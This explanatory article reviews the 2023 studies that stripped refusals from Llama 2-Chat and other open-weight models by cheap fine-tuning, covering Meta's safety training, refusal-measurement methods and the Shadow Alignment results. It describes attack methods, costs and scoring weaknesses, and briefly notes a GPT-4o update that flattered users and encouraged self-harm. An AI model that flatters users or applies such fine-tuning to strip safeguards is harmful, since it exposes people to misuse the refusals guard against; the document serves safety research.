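# Removing refusals from open-weight chat models by cheap fine-tuning: the 2023 Llama 2-Chat studies and their consequences

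## Open-weight chat models and how they are taught to refuse

A large language model is a large file of numbers and a short program that runs them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what text the model produces in reply to a given input, and training sets them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Meta released one such model, Llama 2, in July 2023, and had trained its conversational version, Llama 2-Chat, to refuse harmful requests. That October, several small research teams used further training to remove the refusals, for under $200 and with little loss of general ability. Developers and governments still argue about what this means for releasing model weights.

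Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 as "open source", a looser term than "open-weight". Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" for releases that leave out the training data and training pipeline, as most do. These omissions hardly matter for removing refusals, since anyone training the model further needs the weights and some data of their own, not Meta's. Concordia AI and Z.AI also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall the copies afterward.

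### From base model to chat model

Meta published Llama 2 in two forms, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it lacked time to red-team it, which means attacking a model in-house to find its failures. The plain form is a base model, trained only to predict text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training text contained 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training the whole family took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) prices at about $5 million.

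A base model is awkward to talk to because it may continue a question instead of answering it. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. A chat model answers "Paris". To turn its base model into a chat model, Meta paid annotators to write 27,540 prompts with good answers and trained the model further on these pairs. Meta then trained it with human preferences, using more than a million comparisons between answers.

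### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning. It starts from the existing weights and adjusts them so that particular answers become more likely. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, the quantity that training tries to make small is the loss, here in the notation of Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*:

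$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The answer has $|y|$ tokens; $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that one. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The minus sign makes the loss positive, because logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

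For each batch of examples, the training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a search for an update $\Delta\theta$ to the initial weights $\theta$, so that the finished model has weights $\theta + \Delta\theta$. Touvron and colleagues set the loss on the user's words to zero, so the model learns only to produce the answer, given the prompt.

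The formula applies whatever the content of $y$. If the target answers are polite refusals, fine-tuning makes refusals more likely, and if they are compliant answers to the same prompts, it makes compliance more likely. Meta used the procedure to train the model to refuse, but anyone with a copy of $\theta$ can use it to train the model to comply.

### Meta's three stages of safety training

The developer's training that teaches a chat model to refuse is called safety fine-tuning, and Touvron and colleagues describe three stages of it.

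Meta first collected demonstrations of safe answers. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out an unsafe answer, combining a risk category (crime, hateful or harmful activity, unqualified advice) with an "attack vector", such as a false premise, a misspelling or a request to play a role. They then wrote the answer the model should give, which was meant to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information where possible. These pairs went into the general fine-tuning data, with the safe answer as $y$ in the loss above. Meta stopped after a few thousand demonstrations because the model's own safe answers were by then often more detailed than the average annotator's.

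The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators again wrote provoking prompts, but now compared two answers from the model and picked the safer one. From these choices Meta trained a safety reward model, which is a copy of the chat model altered to put out a single score $r(x, y)$ in place of text. Its basic loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Meta then used the scores to train the chat model. In one method the program draws several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it; in another, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, it updates the weights from the scores as it goes. A second reward model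 scored helpfulness, since the two aims can conflict: detailed instructions for a bomb are helpful in the narrow sense.

The last step was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a harmful prompt, which tended to produce a safer answer. It then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the prompt alone, which built the sentence's effect into the weights. This sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

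The safety training worked, by Meta's measurements. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for hateful text, the share of toxic outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6% in the base version to 0.01% in the chat version. More than 350 people took part in red teaming. (Gade and colleagues give this as the number of people who wrote demonstrations, but Touvron and colleagues give it as the size of the red team.) Over several rounds, the number of prompts per person per hour that got the 7-billion-parameter model to break its rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The model seemed to lose little usefulness. When trained with all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had worded to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

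### Declining a request and being unable to fulfil it

Llama 2-Chat's refusals typically open with "I cannot", which can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it was trained to decline. When Touvron and colleagues counted wrongful refusals, they left out true statements of inability, such as the model's reply that it cannot join a video call. When the model says it cannot explain how to break into a house, it may be declining only because Meta trained it to.

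Meta's choices earlier in training make the second reading likely. Meta excluded some sites full of personal information but did no further filtering of the pretraining text. One reason was that people might want to use the base model for tasks such as detecting hate speech, which requires having seen some. Another was that a model trained on unfiltered text needed fewer examples in safety tuning. So the base model could learn whatever the public internet contained about break-ins or fraud before safety fine-tuning began. Touvron and colleagues write that they tuned the models to avoid dangerous topics and to "diminish any capabilities" the models might offer there, but their refusal results are evidence only about whether the models avoid those topics.

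Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The base model gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the chat model in none, so the base model had already learned such material in pretraining. This comparison alone doesn't show that the chat model retained it, and GPT-4 judged whether answers were harmful, not whether their instructions would work. Gade and colleagues cite jailbreaks, prompts worded to get past refusals, as a sign that the capability survives safety training. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), make the more general claim that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely changes the capabilities themselves. If this is true of refusals, they can be removed without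 teaching the model new knowledge. That would not apply to a model that had never seen the relevant text, which O'Brien and colleagues set out to build by filtering the pretraining data.

### What surrounds a hosted model

Most people use a chat model through a company's website or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the company's servers. The weights stay on those servers, and refusal training is one protection among several. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list the others: input and output filters, customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse, and enforcement of the usage policy. The company can also withdraw an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

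None of these safeguards reliably comes with a downloaded model. Meta published sample code for filtering inputs and outputs, a guide to responsible use, and a policy that prohibits certain uses. Customers who ran Llama 2 on Microsoft's Azure cloud could also switch on Microsoft's content filters. But each of these measures depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" to disable for a user who has the model itself, since that user can run it without them. The licence is still legally binding, but Meta can't see what happens on a private machine, so it would rarely learn of a breach. Gade and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning is the only safeguard left after release.

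### An adversary who holds the weights

Meta's red team tested the model by prompting it and recording its responses, and the attack vectors in the Llama 2 paper are all ways of phrasing a prompt or steering a conversation. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) observe in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that Touvron and colleagues describe their safety work in detail but do not discuss an adversary who retrains the model.

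This gap is strange because Meta expected people to retrain Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues tell developers to do their own safety tuning for each application, and Meta's official guide recommends fine-tuning for custom products. Meta also argued that openness made the model safer, because thousands of outsiders would stress-test it and the community would find and fix problems quickly. That is plausible for flaws that honest users want fixed, but it does little about a user who wants to keep the flaw, because, as Concordia AI and Z.AI note, a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it.

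Qi, Zeng and colleagues described the missing threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and wants. Their attacker can fine-tune a safety-trained model and aims to strip its refusals. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can at least inspect the training data, but no one inspects what someone does with weights they hold. That person can try as often as they like, keep the version that works and pass it on to people who could not have made it. They are still limited by hardware, data and skill. These limits matter for the largest models, and Concordia AI and Z.AI expect the risk at today's frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, but the Llama 2 models were much smaller.

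Later developers planned for attackers who would remove refusals by fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with its open-weight models, states that determined attackers could do this and that OpenAI could not then revoke access. Taking the loss of refusals as given, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might and measured how capable the result was in biology and hacking. It judged that the model stayed below its threshold for high risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats it as established that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples.

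Several studies in 2023 showed that fine-tuning could remove refusals from open-weight chat models. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this to eight models, two of them from the Llama 2-Chat family, with one hundred training examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did much the same to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with as few as ten examples. Gade and colleagues removed refusals from the 13-billion version, and Lermen and colleagues from the 70-billion version. Lermen's team used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each of these last two teams reported spending less than $200.

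## How the loss of refusals is measured

All of these teams measured refusals in roughly the same way. They gave a model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after the extra training, and counted how often it refused. The counts depend on which requests are on the list and on how a person or program decides whether a response is a refusal.

### Refusals, violations and successful attacks

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Yang and colleagues report the violation rate instead, which is the share that a model answers in breach of its safety rules. Papers on jailbreaks usually give an attack success rate (ASR). Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, a follow-up to the 13B and 70B studies on Meta's later Llama 3, defines it in effect as

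$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a_i, b_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $a_i$ the model's answer to request $i$, and $b_i$ the forbidden behaviour that the request asks for. The scoring function $c$ gives 1 if the answer shows that behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

Volkov notes that some authors report $1 - \text{ASR}$ and call it the attack refusal rate. That name is a little misleading, because an answer can fail to show the behaviour without being a refusal. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 10, answers 70 harmfully and produces nonsense for the other 20. Its refusal rate is 10% and its violation rate is 70%, but a scorer that counts every non-refusal as a success will report an ASR of 90%. The violation rate equals one minus the refusal rate only if every answer that isn't a refusal is harmful. Gade and colleagues found a milder version of the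 problem, which they call deflection, where the model doesn't refuse but follows a slightly different instruction from the one it received.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how many attempts a model gets at each request. Gade and colleagues allowed up to three. The refusal rate of the unmodified 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat was 99.03% with one attempt and 98.65% with three, while that of a publicly available Llama 2 variant trained without refusals fell from 13.26% to 2.11%. The three-attempt figure is probably closer to what someone running a model at home would experience.

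### AdvBench and RefusalBench

The October 2023 studies of the 13B and 70B models used two lists of requests. One, AdvBench, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automatically generated jailbreaks. Its relevant part has 520 harmful instructions (rounded to 500 in the paper) on themes such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. According to the paper, an attack succeeds if the model makes a "reasonable attempt" at the task, and deciding this may take human judgment.

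AdvBench is very repetitive. Lermen and colleagues found 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in slightly different words, 19 requests that mention insider trading and 17 that mention a government database. A model that refused only the bomb-making requests would still have a refusal rate of 4.6%. Lermen and colleagues also found few requests about large-scale dangers, and none of the kind they most wanted, such as requests for help with biological weapons.

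The same group therefore built RefusalBench. They chose seven categories of misuse, wrote some requests by hand in each, and had GPT-4 write about ten similar ones for every handwritten one. The result was 783 requests: 143 on hate speech, 110 each on harassment, illegal activities, homicide and misinformation, and 100 each on hacking and weapons. Only seven mention bombs. The ratio of generated to handwritten requests implies fewer than 80 originals, so the benchmark amounts to far fewer than 783 independent tests.

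The revised 70B paper of May 2024 adds 103 requests about copyright, which it counts separately. That seems sensible, since Volkov notes that every known method does poorly on the copyright part of HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, and a model may fail to reproduce a protected text simply because it never memorised it. Lermen and colleagues share RefusalBench only on request, which makes results on it harder for outsiders to check.

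### Four ways to score an answer

Phrase matching takes the least effort. A program searches each answer for stock wording such as "I cannot fulfill your request" and counts a refusal if it finds any. It misses refusals that are worded differently, and it can wrongly count a refusal when a model first objects to a question and then answers it. Yang and colleagues noticed such answers, so they used rules only as a first filter and checked the remaining answers by hand.

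Human annotators can catch such cases, but they cost money. For RefusalBench, Gade and colleagues hired three contractors, shuffled the answers, and hid which model had written each one. What counts as a refusal is somewhat subjective, but the contractors disagreed on only 3% of answers, which the researchers settled themselves.

Yang and colleagues measured harm with OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program built to flag objectionable text. It gives a score between 0 and 1 in each of 11 categories, and they used the highest score as the measure of harm. They warn that this measure is only approximate. It may miss calm, technical instructions for a crime, since these may contain no hateful or violent language.

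The last method gives the request and the answer to a second language model to judge. Volkov counted 11 ways of computing attack success in the literature, six of which used a GPT model as judge, each with its own instructions.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Five hired labellers rated how much each of 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests helped with the forbidden task, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three of the four models tested refused most of the time, so the team included Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, to get enough harmful answers. The table gives the gap between each automatic method's scores and the median human rating.

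| Method | Average bias | Average error where people saw some harm | Agreement on ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| GPT-4 as judge, earlier instructions | +0.208 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.012 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

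A positive bias means the method overrates harm. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the 17 jailbreaks in the same order as people do and −1 if it reverses that order. Phrase matching did badly because many jailbroken answers contained neither a refusal nor useful content. The moderation classifier missed most of the harm that people saw.

Souly and colleagues designed the method that did best in their test, so the result should be treated with some caution. Their test also concerned jailbreaks, and phrase matching probably works better on models fine-tuned to comply, since those tend to answer fluently. Some direct evidence supports this. When a person read all 783 answers from the altered 70B model, the refusal count rose by just one.

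Later work has criticised language-model judges more heavily. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They struggled when an attack distorted the answers, or when the answers came from a model unlike those used to validate the judge. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge correctly, so accuracy over a whole benchmark should be much higher.

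A judge's errors needn't cancel out. In a check of 500 answers in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the judge had wrongly labelled 43 as unsafe and three as safe. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. Llama 2-Chat often adds such material to its refusals, so a judge with this fault would make the unmodified model look less safe than it is and understate how much fine-tuning changed it.

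Changing the judge can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time, according to a rule-based scorer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### Why one model refused 618 requests, then 744

In October 2023, Lermen and colleagues reported that the unmodified Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 618 of the 783 RefusalBench requests, or 78.9%. But their revised paper reports 744 refusals for the same number of requests, or 95%, so at least 126 requests changed from "not refused" to "refused".

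The revised paper gives no reason. Both versions include a list of refusal phrases and a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every request), and report a human check of only the altered model. These details don't show whether the team rescored the old answers or generated new ones.

There are good reasons to doubt the scoring. The October list has eleven phrases and misses some real refusals. One Llama 2-Chat answer printed by Yang and colleagues begins "I'm sorry, but I can't do that", which matches none of them. The scoring program may also have had a bug. The paper describes searching the answers in lower case, but four of the eleven phrases contain capital letters and could never match unless the program converted them to lower case too.

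But phrase matching showed the same model refusing almost everything on AdvBench, so a faulty list would have to fail mainly on RefusalBench, perhaps because requests for hate speech or harassment draw differently worded refusals. A change in setup could also explain the result. When Lermen and colleagues left the system prompt empty and added a simple jailbreak, the unmodified models' refusal rate on AdvBench fell to between 30% and 50%, so prompting alone can shift the count by far more than 126 requests.

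In the 13B study, three human raters found that the unmodified model refused almost every RefusalBench request in every category. The 70B model went through the same safety training, so it is unlikely to have complied with a fifth of them. That makes 744 the more believable of the two figures, and the October count probably missed refusals. The main result holds either way, because the altered model refused fewer than 1% of the requests.

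### Compliance without useful help

A model that has stopped refusing may still not give answers that help someone do harm. Volkov warns that a model with a high attack success rate (ASR) could be producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues repeated an experiment in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic had reportedly bypassed GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. More generally, they found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

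Their scoring formula tries to take this into account:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing at all. An answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5.

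A convincing answer can still be false. Souly and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that a scorer could check the facts. Scorers can't do this for the most dangerous requests, because few people know the right answers and nobody should publish them. Other studies don't measure accuracy. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark an answer harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail, because they were judging whether the model complied. Gade and colleagues had one person rate answers as unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. Such ratings can identify deflections, but a non-specialist can't tell whether a plausible laboratory procedure would work.

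### What multiple-choice tests can show

The teams checked whether altered models had kept their general abilities by running standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. If the score barely changes, fine-tuning has probably erased little knowledge.

Yang and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. A model could score well on such a test and still have become worse at writing a long explanation, keeping its steps in order or detecting its own mistakes.

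In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 models of several sizes by fine-tuning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same, but when another language model graded the quality of written answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the weights to suppress refusal, without any training, caused almost no loss. The "little loss of general ability" reported in the 2023 studies therefore refers only to the tests that the teams ran.

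### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and their toolkit combines willingness and knowledge in one number. They call it effective dangerous capability:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the toolkit takes the most probable option as the answer even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as scored by the StrongREJECT method. The safety gap is the change in $E$ when someone removes the refusals.

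A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and with 90% once its refusals are removed. Its $E$ rises from 0.03 to 0.54, a gap of 0.51. For a larger model with the same compliance rates but 80% accuracy, $E$ rises from 0.04 to 0.72, a gap of 0.68. The two models look almost equally safe before their refusals are removed, because both refuse 95% of dangerous requests and this masks the difference in their accuracy.

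In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests and the altered ones with up to 95%, so the gap between them widened with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed the same trend. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was an exception, since it complied much more often than the other Llama 3 models even before the researchers altered it.

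The product is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and $E$ is too high if a model does worse on the dangerous set than on the harmless one. It also doesn't correct for guessing. A model that picked at random among four options would score 25%, so with full compliance its $E$ would be 0.25. Guessing therefore inflates $E$ most for small models, which makes it hard to tell how much danger really grows with size. Compliance is judged by a language model, whose errors also affect the safety gap.

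## Shadow alignment: one hundred examples against eight models

*Shadow Alignment* was the first of the October 2023 papers to appear. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) date it to 4 October, a day before the paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Yang and colleagues worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory had also developed one of the eight models they altered. The title expresses their view that harmful behaviour remains in a safety-trained model like a shadow, and that a little training brings it out.

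The researchers started from chat models for two reasons. Base models are bad at following instructions, so an altered chat model would be more useful to a wrongdoer. They also wanted to show that developers' safety training was inadequate. The first reason is plausible, but they didn't fine-tune any base model on the same hundred examples, so we can't tell from the paper how much the starting point mattered.

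### Training data and test requests

The team wanted to know how cheaply an attacker could remove a model's refusals, so they had language models write the training data. One model wrote 11,692 different questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, and another answered them. A program then grouped similar questions, and the team drew from across the groups for variety. They checked the final hundred question-and-answer pairs by hand and corrected some of the grammar.

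Some of these hundred examples probably aren't malicious, although the paper calls them that. Besides fraud and physical harm, the 13 categories include legal, financial and medical advice, which OpenAI restricted because it didn't want a chatbot to stand in for a qualified professional. Many people ask for such advice with no bad intent.

The training data excluded three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), and all 200 test requests came from them. To score well, an altered model therefore had to comply with requests outside its training categories rather than repeat memorised answers. The separation is imperfect, because the training categories included fraud and invasion of privacy, and a lot of fraud is illegal activity.

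### One GPU hour on a machine with eight GPUs

Yang and colleagues used full-parameter fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model. They report that it took one GPU hour, meaning one graphics processor running for an hour. Their machine had eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one GPU hour would take seven and a half minutes if all eight ran at once. The paper reports one GPU hour for each of the eight models, even though the larger ones need more computation, and it gives no price.

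A GPU hour measures computing time but not memory, which is harder to get. At two bytes per weight, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes. During ordinary full-parameter training, the program also stores the latest proposed change to each weight and a running record of earlier ones, which commonly brings the total to around 200 gigabytes, more than a single A100 can hold. An attacker following this approach would probably need several processors at once, if only briefly. The team gave hardware limits as its reason for leaving the largest Llama 2-Chat model to future work. The one-hour figure also excludes the work of generating and checking the data.

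### Violation rates before and after

The table gives each model's violation rate on the 200 test requests and its average score on six tests of general ability, before and after training.

| Model | Developer | Violation rate, before → after (%) | Average ability score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Meta | 0.0 → 98.5 | 47.2 → 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Meta | 0.0 → 99.5 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
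| Falcon 7B | Technology Innovation Institute | 25.5 → 99.0 | 35.0 → 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 14.0 → 99.0 | 46.2 → 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | 18.0 → 98.0 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | Baichuan | 19.0 → 99.5 | 57.1 → 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Large Model Systems Organization | 18.0 → 99.5 | 49.5 → 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | Large Model Systems Organization | 8.0 → 98.5 | 55.1 → 55.0 |

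The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused every request before fine-tuning and answered all but about one in 200 afterward. Its perfect starting record gave it no visible advantage over Falcon, which had answered a quarter of the requests before fine-tuning. The amount of safety data made no visible difference either. Yang and colleagues reported that the developers had used between 70,000 and 200,000 safety examples (Falcon's figure is unknown), and every model ended up answering nearly every request.

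After training, the violation rates of all eight models were near 100%, and the highest and lowest differed by only three requests, so the test can't show whether some models were slightly easier to alter than others. Training on fewer examples might have revealed differences, but the team varied the number of examples for only one model, Llama 2-Chat 13B. Its violation rate was 93.0% after 50 examples and 100% after 500 or 2,000, while its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell as the number of examples grew.

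### How harmful the answers were

Two annotators rated the harmfulness of answers from the altered 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a five-point scale. They judged 76% extremely harmful, 18% very harmful, 4% moderately harmful and 2% a little harmful, so the violation rate probably didn't come mostly from evasive or empty answers. But the ratings measure how harmful an answer seemed, not whether it would work.

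In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models on one hundred examples drawn from two, four, eight or ten categories. The automatic harm score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0153, on what appears to be the 0-to-1 scale of OpenAI's moderation classifier. They interpreted this as more categories producing more harm. But the rise is tiny, and the scores are close to zero even though people found similar models' answers extremely harmful. More likely, the classifier missed most of the harm, as it did in the later comparison by Souly and colleagues. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether variety in the training data matters.

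The team also gave five of the models 964 prompts from ToxiGen, the test for hateful text that Meta had used. Toxicity rose in all five, and for Llama 2-Chat 13B it rose thirtyfold. That increase may be less serious than it sounds, because Llama 2-Chat's original toxicity was close to zero.

### What happened to general ability

The six ability tests were MMLU, which is the broadest test of knowledge, grade-school mathematics, hard reasoning puzzles, questions in 11 languages, reading comprehension, and common sense about the physical world. No model's average fell by more than one point, and InternLM's rose by 2.6. No model's MMLU score changed by more than half a point.

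In some of these averages, larger gains and losses cancel out. Baichuan 2 7B gained 7.9 points on the reasoning puzzles and lost 6.3 on physical common sense, while Falcon lost 6.4 on the puzzles and gained 4.3 on common sense. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have suppressed some abilities and that their own training restored them. That could explain the gains but not the losses, whereas random variation would explain both.

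Mathematics is the only test on which scores moved in a consistent direction. Seven of the eight models got worse, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The losses are small, but the models had to write out their working, which MMLU didn't require.

The researchers also used GPT-4 and a reward model to compare the original and altered models' replies to 780 ordinary prompts, and found no obvious difference. On one of the four prompt sets, they checked GPT-4's preferences against a human annotator's, and the two agreed 95% of the time. Comparing replies gives better evidence of preserved ability than multiple-choice scores do. The finding is somewhat at odds with a later result from Dombrowski and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Llama 3 models wrote noticeably worse answers to harmless questions, but the two teams used different training data and grading methods.

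The altered models lost little ability, but their ability was limited to begin with. The altered Llama 2-Chat 13B solved 41% of the grade-school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues open their paper by warning that terrorists could use subverted models to build bombs or chemical weapons. They showed that such a model would try to answer, but nothing they measured suggests that a model this weak could help someone build those weapons.

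### Longer conversations

Each training example was one question and one answer. To see whether the change would last through a conversation, two annotators took 30 requests that the altered model had already answered harmfully and kept talking to it for up to four turns. After the second turn, the model was still giving unsafe answers in 28 of the 30 conversations, and the share dropped slightly over the third and fourth. The researchers guess that the model's ability to hold a conversation came from its developer's original training and survived intact, so they only had to change what it was willing to say. Because every conversation began with a harmful answer, the experiment doesn't test requests that only turn harmful later.

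### Chinese and French

The training examples were all in English. The team translated the 200 test requests with Google Translate and tried them on two of the 13-billion-parameter models. The table shows violation rates, in per cent, before and after the English training.

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.0 → 99.5 | 19.5 → 98.5 | 19.0 → 92.5 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.0 → 99.5 | 7.0 → 88.0 | 17.5 → 97.0 |

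(The paper's text gives the original Chinese and French rates as 19.0% and 17.5%, but these are the French rates of the two different models.)

Meta's safety training carried over only partly to other languages, since the unaltered Llama model refused every request in English but failed on about a fifth of the translated ones. Some of those failures may not have been serious. In one French answer printed in the paper, the unaltered model offers to help, then switches to English and declines. The model from Baichuan, a Chinese company, refused most reliably in Chinese, and it also kept the most refusals in Chinese after fine-tuning, about 24 in 200. Refusals may be harder to remove in the language where the developer worked on them most, but two models are too few to tell.

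Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), a team that included Meta researchers, tested the language effect much more thoroughly in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B on one hundred harmful examples in each of nine languages separately, then tested every version in all nine. Training in any one language weakened refusals in the others. They used test requests written by other groups and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed, so their result doesn't depend on the test requests or scoring used in *Shadow Alignment*. They believed they were the first to find this transfer between languages, although Yang and colleagues had reported it for Chinese and French a year earlier.

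### A test set from the same source

The study's main weakness is that the same model wrote both the training and test questions from the same policy document. The topics differed, but the questions probably resemble each other in length and phrasing. A model trained on such questions might comply more readily with similar ones than with requests a person wrote from scratch.

A later experiment suggests that the choice of test mattered. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat 7B on the same hundred pairs but tested it on 50 questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with a separate classifier as judge. Harmful answers rose from 2% to about 61%, compared with 98.5% in the original study. The classifier checked for harmful content, whereas Yang's team mainly separated refusals from everything else. That difference could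 explain part of the gap, as could differences in training. A 61% rate is still a severe failure, but Yang and colleagues' statement that the altered models "almost always" commit violations seems to apply only to their own test set.

### Comparisons the study left out

Yang and colleagues compared each altered model only with its original. They didn't try jailbreak prompts on the same 200 requests, so their results don't measure how much fine-tuning adds to what an attacker could already get with careful wording. Gong and colleagues later compared fine-tuning with rewriting the system prompt and with editing selected facts stored in the weights. They found that fine-tuning was the most effective of the three, and that hostile system prompts did not work on Llama 2-Chat 7B.

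The study also had no control group trained on harmless examples, so it's hard to say whether the content of the hundred pairs weakened the models' refusals or whether any further training would have done so. Qi, Zeng and colleagues included such a control in the paper they published the next day, and found that harmless data weakened refusals too. Harmful data is much more effective, however. Huang and colleagues experimented on a Llama 2 7B model that had gone through separate safety training. Further training on ordinary sentences labelled by sentiment barely changed how harmful its answers were, while training on harmful data made them much more harmful. So the content of the examples was probably the main reason refusals weakened in *Shadow Alignment*.

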